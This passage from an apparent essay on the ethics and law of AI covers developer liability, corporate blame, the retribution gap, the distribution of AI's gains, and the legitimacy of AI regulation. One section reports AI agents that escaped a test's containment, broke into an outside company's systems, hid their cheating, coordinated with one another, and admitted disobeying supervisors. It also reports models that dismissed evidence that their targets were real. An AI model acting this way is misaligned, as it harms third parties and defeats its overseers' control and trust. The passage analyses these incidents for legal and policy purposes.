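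The punitive damages Weil proposes look more like a price than a punishment, because the court would base them on the expected loss rather than the developer's guilt, and a developer that paid could carry on. Traditional punitive damages require malice or at least recklessness, and the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that they should rarely be ten times the compensation or more. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, an award of $1 trillion would be 100,000 times the compensation, so Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation and perhaps a change in constitutional law. A retributivist would object to calling the award a punishment if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution.

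Treating the payment as a price avoids that objection but raises another. In an experiment by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), six daycare centers in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late. About twice as many parents then came late, apparently because they felt that they were paying for a service. Developers might likewise come to think that they have bought the right to endanger people. This matters less if the price is high enough to change what they do, but it matters a great deal to those who think that nobody may buy the right to risk other people's lives.

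### When nobody intended the break-in

In 2026, more than a thousand autonomous AI agents from OpenAI escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for answers to an assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their human supervisors. Anthropic described four other intrusions that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted evidence that the systems they attacked were real.

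If human employees had done what OpenAI's agents did, prosecutors would have had an easy case. But the main federal hacking statute applies to people who access a computer intentionally, and no one at OpenAI meant to access Hugging Face's systems. The people who set up the exercise could still be to blame for a lesser fault. They were negligent if competent engineers would have found the gap in the containment, and reckless if they suspected a gap and went ahead anyway. The first developer whose model escapes may honestly be surprised, but after several public incidents, a developer that runs the same kind of test on a badly isolated network has little excuse.

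Compensation does not have to wait for these judgments. The outline of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If that liability does not depend on fault, Hugging Face could recover its costs without proving which engineer made which mistake. This seems fair, because OpenAI chose to run the exercise and expected to benefit from it, while Hugging Face had no part in it. Liability without fault also encourages developers to take precautions that a court would not have thought to require.

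The scope of a clause on "unintended" actions depends on whose intent counts. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the criminal intended the attack but the developer did not. A clause covering everything the developer did not intend would make the developer pay for most misuse. If the clause covered only actions that nobody intended, the hospital would be left to sue the criminal, who probably has no money. The broad version protects victims better, but it makes a developer with excellent safeguards pay for the harm done by a determined user who gets past them.

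Liability for accidents during tests should mainly encourage developers to isolate their tests properly. It might also lead them to run fewer tests, but a developer that tests less is more likely to release a model that does damage later, and it would be liable for that damage too. Liability can't cover damage that exceeds a developer's assets, so Congress would still have to require insurance or let officials stop the most dangerous projects in advance.

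### Blaming a company

Sometimes a company does wrong although no individual in it seems to deserve much blame. In *Group Agency* (2011), the political theorists Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how this can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a company will run a dangerous test only if the network is sealed, the model follows instructions, and the company's monitors would catch an escape in time. Its three directors vote on each condition separately.

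| | Is the network sealed? | Does the model follow instructions? | Would monitors catch an escape? | Should the test go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | The company runs the test |

Suppose a company's board votes separately on each condition that a test must meet to be safe. Every director thinks the test is unsafe, but they doubt different conditions, so each condition wins a majority and the company goes ahead. Each director can truthfully say that they would have stopped the test. List and Pettit argue that the company itself can be responsible, because it faces a morally significant choice, can gather and understand the evidence, and controls what it does. They also argue on practical grounds that if we blamed only individuals,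 people could organize their companies so that nobody was ever to blame.

The directors may be less innocent than they appear in the table. They could have noticed that their procedure was leading to a result all of them rejected, and a director who noticed and kept quiet shares the blame. But blaming the company would still be necessary, because real decisions pass through hundreds of people who never see the whole table.

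A company can't feel remorse or go to prison, so the burden of punishing it falls on people. Shareholders have a weak complaint about fines, because they would have kept the profits if the gamble had paid off. But dissolving the company would also put its receptionist out of work and cut off hospitals that use its models, although neither did anything wrong. Dissolution is easier to defend when a company has repeatedly hidden serious dangers and would probably do so again. A court would still have to decide what happens to the model weights. If the aim is incapacitation, the court should not let the company's creditors sell them to the highest bidder.

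### Punishing AI systems

The philosopher John Danaher thinks that cases like the Hugging Face break-in will become more common and that people will find them hard to accept. In "Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap" (2016), he argues roughly as follows:

1. When an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment.
2. As machines do more of our work, they will cause more of the harm.
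3. The machines will not deserve punishment, because they lack the understanding that guilt requires.
4. Often their makers and users will not deserve it either, because they neither intended nor foresaw the harm.
5. Therefore, people will increasingly want to punish someone when nobody deserves it.

Danaher calls this a retribution gap. He worries that the public will demand scapegoats, or lose respect for courts that refuse to punish them. The gap might also lead people to give up retribution altogether, which some critics of harsh sentencing would welcome.

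Premise 4 is less secure for frontier AI than for most machines. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities and publish reports about the risks, so they foresee the general kind of harm even when they can't foresee the particular accident. If a developer took unreasonable risks with a model it knew to be dangerous, somebody deserves blame and there is no gap. The gap remains for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented.

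Premise 3 may also become harder to defend. OpenAI's agents acknowledged that they were breaking their instructions and tried to conceal it, which would be strong evidence of guilt in a human. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, already counts certain disasters as a "critical harm" if a model, acting without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. To apply this test, a court might have to decide whether the model's conduct would count as reckless or intentional in a human. But the definition does not require anyone to find the model itself guilty.

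A few legal scholars have proposed criminal liability for AI systems themselves. Retributivists could accept this only if a system could understand that its act was wrong and could have refrained from it, and perhaps only if it could suffer. The agents' messages show that they could represent a rule and their own breach of it, but a model trained on human writing might produce such messages without any moral understanding.

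Deterrence fits AI systems poorly because a developer can change a model's behavior directly by retraining it, rather than threatening it and hoping it responds. It is also unclear which system a court should punish when a thousand copies took part in a break-in and the developer can start another thousand tomorrow. Deleting the weights would incapacitate them all, but an owner can delete a faulty program without a trial. Calling the deletion a punishment therefore adds little except condemnation, which might draw attention away from the people who built and ran the system.

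Salib and Goldstein argue on safety grounds that AI systems should be allowed to own property. This would make it more practical to hold an AI itself liable, since a court could order it to pay its victims from its own funds. An AI with plans for its money would also have a reason to avoid doing harm. But a developer could give its most dangerous work to an AI that owned almost nothing, much as some shipping companies put each tanker in a separate company with few other assets. To prevent this, the law would have to make the developer pay any damages its AI could not.

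## Who bears the risks and costs of AI and who gains

Liability moves the cost of an accident from the victim to the developer, but most gains and losses from AI do not come from accidents. AI policy also affects who is exposed to danger, who pays for the rules, and who gets the wealth and power that AI brings. For example, a translator in Nairobi may lose her work to a frontier model, and could die along with everyone else if it caused a global catastrophe, even though she owns no part of the company that built it.

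A law can improve one of these distributions and worsen another. Licensing that lowers the chance of an engineered pandemic protects nearly everyone, but the paperwork may drive small developers out of business, and the remaining developers can then charge more. A law can also protect some groups more than others. A rule that prevents AI-assisted hacking helps a rural hospital with old software more than a bank that can afford good defenses.

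### Principles for judging a distribution

Utilitarians favor the policy that produces the greatest total welfare, whoever receives it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) points out that an extra dollar benefits a poor person more than a rich one, so moving money toward the poor can raise the total. But a utilitarian will also let a few people lose badly if others gain more in total.

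Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own class, wealth or talents. He thought they would accept economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off group as much as possible, a rule he called the difference principle. This rule would allow the founder of an AI company to become a billionaire if every alternative would leave the poorest with less. The economist John Harsanyi also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but he argued that someone with an equal chance of being anybody would choose the society with the highest average welfare.

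The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that it matters morally whether everyone has enough, but that gaps above that level don't matter in themselves. This view, called sufficiency, needs a line between enough and too little, which is hard to draw. Egalitarians think the gap itself is bad. Derek Parfit objected that making the rich poorer would then be good in one way, even if nobody else gained. Most egalitarians accept this but add that equality is one of several values. They can also point out that large gaps have bad effects, since great wealth buys influence over elections and officials.

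### Owners, workers and patients

Suppose a government is choosing among no limits on AI, a licensing law, and a public share in AI profits. The choice affects the owners of AI companies, workers whom AI displaces, and patients waiting for new treatments. The invented numbers below represent the welfare of a typical member of each group, leaving out the chance of catastrophe.

| Policy | Owners | Displaced workers | Patients | Total | Worst-off group | Largest gap |
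|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 100 | 20 | 40 | 160 | 20 | 80 |
| Licensing | 75 | 34 | 36 | 145 | 34 | 41 |
| Public share in profits | 60 | 32 | 55 | 147 | 32 | 28 |

With no limits, treatments arrive soonest, but many patients cannot pay for them. Licensing slows job losses but also delays treatments. The public share lets jobs disappear quickly, but uses some of the profits to support workers and pay for patients' care.

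If the groups are equal in size, total welfare is highest with no limits. Licensing is best under the difference principle, because the worst-off group gets 34, compared with 20 or 32 under the other options. An egalitarian who wants the smallest gap would choose the public share.

The utilitarian result can change once we account for the size of each group, because there are far fewer owners of AI companies than workers or patients. With five workers and four patients for every owner, the totals become 360 for no limits, 389 for licensing and 440 for the public share. A utilitarian would then favor the public share, as the egalitarian does.

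The difference principle ranks licensing above the public share because workers are 2 points better off, although patients are 19 points worse off. Many people who care about the worst off would not accept so large a loss for so small a gain. Rawls could reply that he meant the principle for a society's main institutions taken together, not for choosing between single laws. He also set serious illness aside when he developed his theory, so it gives little guidance about patients.

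For someone who believes in sufficiency, the best policy depends on how much is enough. If 30 is enough, licensing and the public share both give everyone enough, so neither is better. If people need 50, every policy leaves somebody short, but the public share leaves only the workers short.

### Nozick's question about how people got their holdings

Nozick rejected all of these comparisons. On his entitlement theory, people are entitled to what they have if they acquired it justly from nature or received it from someone who was entitled to it, and past injustices must be put right. Knowing who has what therefore isn't enough to tell whether a distribution is just. Nozick imagined a society with a perfectly fair distribution in which a million people each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Chamberlain ends up with $250,000 and the distribution has changed, but everyone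 who paid did so willingly. Similarly, if 50 million people choose to pay $20 a month for a chatbot, its developer receives $12 billion a year.

Critics answer that such purchases also affect people who took no part in them. Chamberlain's fans may not mind his wealth, but their neighbors' children will grow up in a society where he has more influence than they do. With AI, these third parties include workers whom the chatbot replaces, though Nozick would not count losing a job to a competitor as an injustice.

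Nozick placed one condition on acquiring property, adapted from Locke. Taking something that nobody owns must not leave others worse off than if it had stayed free for all to use. Nobody may claim the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. But a medical researcher who invents a drug and sells it only on his own terms meets the condition, because patients are no worse off than if he had invented nothing. By this reasoning, patients have no claim to share in treatments that AI companies develop, even if sharing would cost the companies little.

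The condition might protect workers in a more extreme future. People who own nothing can usually live by selling their labor. If AI made that labor almost worthless while a few people owned the land, water and power stations, everyone else might be worse off than if nobody owned these things and anyone could farm. Nozick's theory would then require the owners to compensate them.

Nozick's theory also requires redress if developers wronged people when they built their models, for example by using writers' work without permission. Nozick suggested that when nobody can trace the effects of past injustice, arranging society to help the worst-off group might serve as a rough remedy. But this argument requires proof that developers did something wrong, and large profits alone are not proof.

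### How safety rules can favor large companies

Suppose a license costs every developer $50 million a year in testing, security and paperwork. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would barely be affected, because the license would take 0.1% of that revenue. A company with $200 million would spend 25% of its revenue and might have to close.

Legislators can exempt small developers or give them lighter duties, as FRONTIER does with its spending thresholds, but a small developer may still build a dangerous model. Legislators could instead require the same tests of every developer and charge each one according to its revenue. If five large companies and ten small ones like those above split a total cost of $750 million by revenue, each large company would pay about $149 million and each small one about $600,000. The large companies would object that they were subsidizing their rivals,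 and cheaper entry might leave the public with more developers to watch.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, the software engineer Duncan (2026) accuses a handful of companies of doing this with AI, using fear to lock everyone else out. He considers extinction about as remote a concern as a planet-killing asteroid and worries more about cheap AI-assisted attacks on power and water systems.

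Dario Amodei is an obvious target for this suspicion. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory testing by qualified third parties for models above a threshold of computing power, and would let the government block those that pose unacceptable risks. His company, Anthropic, can afford the tests, and a rival might not be able to. But a company can gain from a rule that also saves lives, as a maker of seat belts gains from a law requiring them. Anthropic's motives are a reason to check the rule's details, especially whether a cheaper version would protect people equally well. If Duncan is right about extinction, the benefit of licensing shrinks and the loss of competition matters more by comparison.

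Capture can also make rules too weak. The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have made it hard for the government to block any model, including Anthropic's own. An industry that wrote its own licensing law might require enough paperwork to discourage newcomers while setting standards low enough that its own models always passed.

### Patients who wait

The threshold formula for catastrophic risk counts delayed treatments against limits on AI, but its total doesn't show that the delay mainly harms people who are already ill. A patient who dies during a year's delay can't make up the loss later, while a healthy investor who loses a year's profit can.

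Limits on AI are only one cause of delay, however. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process. He thinks regulators could shorten this by accepting AI simulations in place of some experiments once the simulations work, and he worries more about rules that slow medicine than about too little regulation of it. Suppose a safety test delays a useful model by three months, but better drug rules bring treatments discovered with it to patients a year sooner. Patients would still get those treatments nine months earlier overall, and the test would still protect the public.

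Faster drug approval is a good way to compensate the sick for a limit on AI, because it gives them what the limit took away. It would not help everyone, since it may come too late for some people or let a harmful drug through. Congress might also pass the AI limit and never reform drug approval. A legislator who relies on the reform to make the limit fair should therefore try to pass the two together.

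### People in other countries

Everyone shares the risk of extinction from AI, but the profits go mainly to shareholders in a few countries. Poorer countries may also lose a route out of poverty. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that many countries have grown richer by exporting goods made with cheap labor, an advantage that automation can remove. Poor countries also have little say in the rules. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) cites a United Nations report on major international efforts to govern AI, which found that the seven G7 countries had joined all of them and more than a hundred countries had joined none.

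Rawls applied the difference principle only within a society. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that rich peoples should help poor ones build decent institutions, but owe them no further transfers after that. Philosophers such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge think trade ties countries together so closely that principles of justice should apply across borders.

People who disagree about whether rich countries should share their wealth with poorer ones can still agree that some risks are wrong to impose on other countries. For example, someone who thinks Americans owe Kenyans no share of American wealth can still think it wrong to put Kenyans' lives at risk for American profit.

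Strict limits can hurt people abroad too. *Silicon Sovereigns* reports that many in developing countries worry more about missing out on AI than about its misuse. A ban on publishing model weights might protect a clinic in rural Kenya from a pandemic but also take away the only medical model it could afford. Rich countries that impose such a ban could pay for the clinic's access to a screened service, though the clinic would need a reliable internet connection to use it.

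### Future generations

People not yet born cannot vote, sue or buy shares, but they have the most to lose from extinction. They lose much less from a delay. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits every year for 10,000 years. A one-year delay would deprive future people of one ten-thousandth of the total, so they would gain overall if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.01 percentage points. With the same delay, a patient who will die within the year may miss the benefits entirely, so the interests of future people conflict with those of the sick. Counting future people therefore strengthens the case for a temporary limit, but gives less support to a permanent ban, which would deprive them of all the benefits.

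Parfit raised a difficulty for claims made on behalf of future people. A major AI policy would change where people work and whom they meet, and so which children are born. Most people living two centuries later would not have existed under a different policy, so they can hardly complain that it made them worse off. If humanity dies out, there will be no future people to complain. Utilitarians avoid the problem by comparing total welfare regardless of who exists. Defenders of theories based on each individual's complaint, such as Scanlon's, have more trouble explaining what would be wrong with extinction beyond the deaths of people now alive.

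Economists discount later benefits, giving them less weight than immediate ones. At a discount rate of 4% a year, a benefit a century from now counts for about a fiftieth of the same benefit today. This makes sense for money, which people can invest in the meantime. But Frank Ramsey, the British mathematician who founded this branch of economics, called it "ethically indefensible" to discount people's welfare merely because they live later.

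### Proposals for sharing the gains

In 2020, before any company had earned much from general-purpose AI, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause. A company that signed it would promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous. In their illustrative version, it would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything beyond. In their example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion, roughly a tenth of its profit.

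Companies have less to lose by signing early, when nobody knows which of them will win. A developer with a small chance of earning trillions gives up little on average by promising to share them. The people in Rawls's thought experiment similarly agree to share before learning who is rich. The promise is voluntary, so even Nozick could approve. But the companies that care least about sharing are the most likely to refuse. The thresholds, which are set as shares of world output, are also very high. With world output above $100 trillion, a company would owe nothing on its first $100 billion of annual profit.

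Proposals since 2025 rely more on the state. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of the largest American AI companies (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). He estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. A seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block company decisions it thought would hurt the public.

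According to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, the tax would apply to companies with $200 million in annual AI sales. If the full tax applied as soon as a company reached that threshold, a company just below it would have a strong reason not to grow. O'Keefe and colleagues designed their brackets to avoid such a jump. Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the tax to put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad.

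Sanders justifies the public stake partly by saying that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". This argument concerns how the companies acquired their wealth, which Nozick thought relevant, but it doesn't fit the bill's dividend, which goes only to Americans. The same $350 billion a year, divided among everyone in the world, would come to about $43 each. The difference principle would not support equal payments to all Americans either, since rich people would receive them too. If the fund paid only the roughly 36 million Americans below the official poverty line, each would get nearly $10,000.

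President Trump has also backed a public stake. OpenAI would donate shares to a proposed fund, while Anthropic was not taking part, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Stan reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026) that the plan had no legal mechanism in June. Vice President JD Vance said that Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Pre-distribution means giving people assets or skills so that they need fewer transfers later. In Britain, the MP Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

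OpenAI itself favors a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's policy paper also recommends higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings. The paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls these ideas "early and exploratory". *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may want public stakes as insurance against regulation. The suspicion has some basis, because a government that owns half of an industry loses money when it restrains that industry. If a safety order cut the value of the companies in Sanders's fund by a tenth, the fund would lose $700 billion and each American would lose about $100 a year in dividends. Voters might then press officials to leave a dangerous model on sale.

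Other proposals would tax the use of AI. Companies often charge for tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In a May 2025 interview with Axios, Amodei suggested a "token tax" of 3% of revenue (*UBI*, 2025). He has since proposed paying for a basic income through taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax, without naming a rate. Irwin, Wu and Barez favor a surcharge at the point of sale (*Token Taxes*, 2026). An American bill would tax tokens and spend the revenue on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Some progressives would instead tax the electricity that data centers use (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). In September 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill that would make the companies gaining most from AI pay into a trust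 fund for workers, jobseekers and communities (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026).

The economists Korinek and Lockwood argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that governments, which now rely mainly on taxing wages, would lose most of that revenue if AI did most of the work. They recommend moving first toward taxes on consumption. In their view, a token tax makes sense when a person buys a chatbot subscription, but not when a hospital uses AI to schedule operations, because taxing business use discourages investment. A tax on computing power would also discourage investment, though it might suit a later stage in which AI systems themselves produce and use most of the economy's resources.

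Korinek and Lockwood would also tax economic rents, which are returns above what investors need to make an investment worthwhile. If investors would build a data center for a return of 8% and it earns 30%, the state can tax much of the extra 22 percentage points without stopping the project. But many AI investments fail, and investors may need the chance of a 30% return on the successes to offset the failures. A government that mistook this reward for a rent and taxed it would discourage investment.

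### Whether safety law should pursue a fair distribution

Many economists think that safety law should aim only at safety and leave fairness to taxes. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave the standard argument in 1994. They argued that taxing the rich discourages them from earning, but that changing a legal rule to take the same amount from them discourages earning just as much and also makes the rule less effective at its main purpose.

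The three-group example shows how strong this argument can be. If the government sets no limits, taxes the owners 40 points and loses 4 in collecting the tax, it can give 16 to workers and 20 to patients, which leaves the groups with 60, 36 and 60. The total is higher than under licensing or the public share, the worst-off group has more, and the gap is smaller. Anyone who supported licensing only to protect workers should prefer the tax. Supporters of licensing would then have to justify it by the danger of the models, which the table leaves out.

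Keeping fairness out of safety decisions also prevents abuse. A licensing board that could reject a safe model because it would displace accountants could reject almost any useful model, and every threatened profession would lobby the board. The board might also approve a dangerous model because poor people could afford it, even though they would be exposed to the danger along with everyone else.

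The main reply is that a tax helps displaced workers only if Congress passes it, and none of the American tax and ownership bills described above has become law. If these workers will receive nothing, the choice may be between leaving them with 20 points under no limits and 34 under licensing. Taxes also become harder to pass as wealth grows more concentrated, because the owners can spend more on opposing them. And if half of the 40 points were lost to avoidance and administration, bringing workers up to 34 would leave patients at 46, and the total would fall to 140, lower than under any of the original policies.

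Money also can't make up for every unfair effect, least of all death, and a national tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it. If a developer tested a risky system only in poor countries, exposing people there to the risk would itself be unfair, and a safety law could properly forbid it.

The reply is strongest when several rules would protect people equally well. For example, charging developers for tests according to their revenue is fairer than charging them all the same fee, and no less safe. The reply is a much weaker reason to accept more danger or to stop a safe model. A legislature may still slow automation to protect workers, but it should do so through a labor law defended on those grounds, because calling job losses a safety risk would let officials restrict AI without showing that anyone is in danger.

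## Who has the right to decide on AI limits

Congress, a licensing board, a private auditor and a company's directors might all choose the same safety rule for a frontier model. People could still have good reason to accept it from one and not another, because a sensible rule can come from a body that has no right to impose it.

### Legitimacy, authority, justice and popularity

Legitimacy, the moral right to make and enforce rules, differs from authority, the power to create duties to obey. If Congress has authority over developers, they ought to follow its rules, even poor ones, because Congress made them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes philosophers who separate legitimacy from authority, though most people assume that the first brings the second. On these philosophers' view, a state might be entitled to fine a developer for breaking a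 rule that the developer had no moral duty to follow. Legitimacy also differs from popularity and from justice, which depends on whether a rule gives people what they are owed.

Suppose Congress holds public hearings and then votes to make developers wait six months before releasing any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Researchers later discover that the most dangerous models are small, specialized ones below the threshold. The law was a mistake because it delays harmless models and misses dangerous ones. But Congress had the right to pass it, and a developer that disagrees should campaign for repeal rather than secretly release its model early.

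Suppose an official orders a company not to publish a model's weights, although no statute authorizes her to do so, and tests later show that the model would have helped terrorists make a virus. Her order was wise but illegitimate. The company had a duty not to publish because of the danger, and would have had that duty even if she had said nothing. If she had been wrong about the danger, the company could have ignored her order.

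Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" differently, to mean a widespread belief that power is rightfully exercised. This belief matters in practice because people comply more readily with rule-makers they consider rightful. But the public can wrongly believe that a demagogue has the right to rule, so the belief doesn't establish the moral right.

### Five accounts of the right to rule

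John Locke based the right to rule on consent, writing that nobody can be "subjected to the political power of another without his own consent". Consent to be ruled differs from consent to a risk, since a developer might accept Congress's authority and still detest every rule it makes. David Hume objected that most states began in violence and hardly anyone was ever asked for their consent. Locke thought that people consent tacitly by staying in a country. Hume compared this to telling a man who was carried onto a ship asleep that he accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Tacit consent is more plausible for companies, which choose where to incorporate and sell. But if consent has to be real and voluntary, almost no law is legitimate, so the lack of consent is no more an objection to AI limits than to other laws.

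Joseph Raz argued that a body has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following its orders than by judging for yourself. Developers have a strong reason not to endanger the public. Suppose that out of every 100 new models, developers judging alone would mistakenly release five dangerous ones, while a board that could compare every company's tests would let through two, without holding back any more harmless ones. Developers would then do better to follow the board, so on Raz's account its decision should replace their own weighing of the reasons. If the board has already considered that a model could speed up medical research, the developer cannot cite that benefit as grounds for disobeying.

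A board could also help developers coordinate when each would spend three more months on testing if its rivals did the same. Still, the board's authority might cover release dates but not a technical question that the company's engineers understand better. Critics object that Raz's test doesn't require the board to be elected, so a panel of wise engineers could pass it.

Citizens disagree about AI, and somebody's judgment has to prevail. The American philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that only democracy publicly treats people as equals in settling such disagreements. A developer that breaks a law because it was outvoted puts its own judgment above everyone else's. David Estlund pointed out that flipping a coin is also fair, but a coin flip doesn't take anyone's opinion into account. On Christiano's account, it matters how an AI limit was made. A law is suspect if developers drafted it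 privately and bought the votes for it, and so is an executive review of models that no statute authorizes.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, the principle of public justification is that a coercive law is justified only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it, so a fair vote is not enough. Charles Larmore bases the principle on the respect people owe one another where force is possible. John Rawls applied it mainly to constitutions and basic justice, so an ordinary licensing law could be legitimate because it was made under a constitution that reasonable citizens accept. Gerald Gaus applied the principle to individual laws.

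The two also differed about which reasons count. A believer might support a ban on superintelligence because she believes only God should create minds, a union organizer because she fears for wages, and a computer scientist because he fears losing control of it. Many followers of Rawls would count only reasons that all citizens could share, which excludes the believer's. Gaus would let each person rely on their own reasons, as a buyer and a seller do in a trade. But he would also let people reject a law for their own reasons, which makes laws harder to justify.

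Christopher Wellman, another American philosopher, compares the state to a rescuer. You may take a stranger's boat without permission to save someone from drowning, and the state may restrict you for a similar reason. The state's justification, in Wellman's words, is "not merely the services it provides you, but the benefits it provides others". A developer that never asked for protection therefore has no complaint about a safety rule that protects other people without burdening the developer unreasonably. The account covers only rescue from serious peril, so it would not support limits meant to protect translators' jobs. It also leaves open who should do the rescuing, and developers would receive conflicting orders if every organization that feared a disaster could issue them.

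### When reasonable people disagree about the risk

The dispute over catastrophic risk is a hard case for public justification. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest prize for their work on machine learning. As Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, notes, Bengio and Hinton are very sure that AI threatens humanity's existence and that governments should act immediately, while LeCun is very sure that this is ridiculous. An opponent of licensing could use their disagreement as follows:

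1. A coercive law is legitimate only if every reasonable citizen has sufficient reason to accept it.
2. The case for licensing depends on the chance of catastrophe being above some level.
3. Some reasonable, informed people believe that it is below that level.
4. Those people have no sufficient reason to accept the law.
5. Therefore, the law is illegitimate.

Defenders of public justification ask what citizens would have reason to accept if they were better informed, so nobody can veto a law out of ignorance or wishful thinking. The disagreement in premise 3 might vanish among citizens with complete information, but no legislator knows what such citizens would think. It remains among citizens who are only as well informed as today's experts. Hadfield observes that the people best placed to answer some of these questions work for AI companies and are bound to secrecy. Disclosure rules could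 therefore make later laws easier to justify, but only if the findings become public. Hadfield's own proposal, a registry of frontier models, would disclose them only to the government.

Rawls wanted citizens who argue about basic political questions to rely on "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". A forecast of a 10% chance of extinction fails that test. But it is uncontroversial that models have broken into outside systems, and that leading experts disagree about what could come next. That disagreement can give a skeptic a reason to accept the $200 billion licensing law discussed earlier, which would make premise 4 false. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% but thinks there is a one in ten chance that the experts who say 10% are right. Her overall estimate should then be about 1.1% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%), which is above the 0.4% at which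 the law becomes worthwhile. Because the highest figure can easily dominate an average, only forecasts with serious evidence behind them should count, and people will disagree about which those are.

Some skeptics will still reject the law. Many liberals hold that the burden of justification falls on whoever interferes, so if citizens cannot agree, there should be no law. To illustrate, the table lists each law's expected net benefit, in billions of dollars, for three citizens who disagree only about the probability of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. All three assume that disclosure would cost $1 billion and remove 2% of the risk, licensing would cost $200 billion and remove half, and a ban would cost $3 trillion and remove 90%.

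| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Disclosure | Licensing | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +199 | +4,800 | +6,000 |
| 1% | +19 | +300 | −2,100 |
| 0.1% | +1 | −150 | −2,910 |

Disclosure is the only option that every citizen considers better than no law. The most worried citizen gets far less protection than she thinks necessary, because the least worried one can veto anything stronger. A fourth citizen who put the chance at 0.01% would reject disclosure too, leaving no law at all. Critics call this the empty set objection and consider it the strongest objection to public justification.

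Gaus replied that most people prefer an imperfect shared rule to having none. A skeptical developer might accept a national disclosure law, for example, to avoid following 50 different state laws. But none of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws, so none fully offers that advantage. The reply also works better for rules that people need in order to cooperate, such as traffic laws, than for precautions against a danger that some people think is imaginary.

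A deeper problem with treating "no law" as the neutral result is that the police and courts protect developers' projects even when no law limits them. If the most worried citizen blocks the entrance to a data center, the police will remove her. She can demand a justification for that force, because it protects a project whose danger she lacks sufficient reason to accept. A defender of the presumption against coercion might say that the police are enforcing ordinary property law, which nearly everyone has reason to accept. That is true of property law in general, but people accept it on the understanding that owners will not use their property to endanger everyone else.

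Giving each citizen a veto cannot settle whether to pass a law limiting AI if the state would force some people to live with a decision they reasonably reject either way. The best justification it can offer those people is that it made the decision fairly. Some of them will also deny that the law is publicly justified. *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification* argues that the law can stand anyway if the correct view of public justification supports it, but officials must then decide which view is correct.

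### Legislatures and expert agencies

Under Christiano's account, an elected legislature has the strongest claim to decide on AI limits. Its members cannot examine each model, but they can decide how much danger the public should accept and let an agency determine whether a model exceeds that limit. Congress could, for example, forbid any release that raised the yearly chance of 10,000 deaths by more than one in a million. Engineers could then estimate the risk without deciding how much is tolerable. If the statute only required the agency to approve "safe" models, the agency would have to decide that too.

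The legislature might also fail to act. The philosopher Fabienne Peter asks what follows if an elected government does not protect people from a serious threat, and argues that legitimacy depends on more than respect for the citizens' will. The case for undemocratic action is strongest when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is strong and the democratic process is failing. Solid evidence that a particular model was about to help someone spread a virus might meet these conditions. A general fear of superintelligence does not, because the experts disagree. Even experts who are right face Estlund's question, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", because being right does not by itself entitle them to rule.

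### Private auditors licensed by the state

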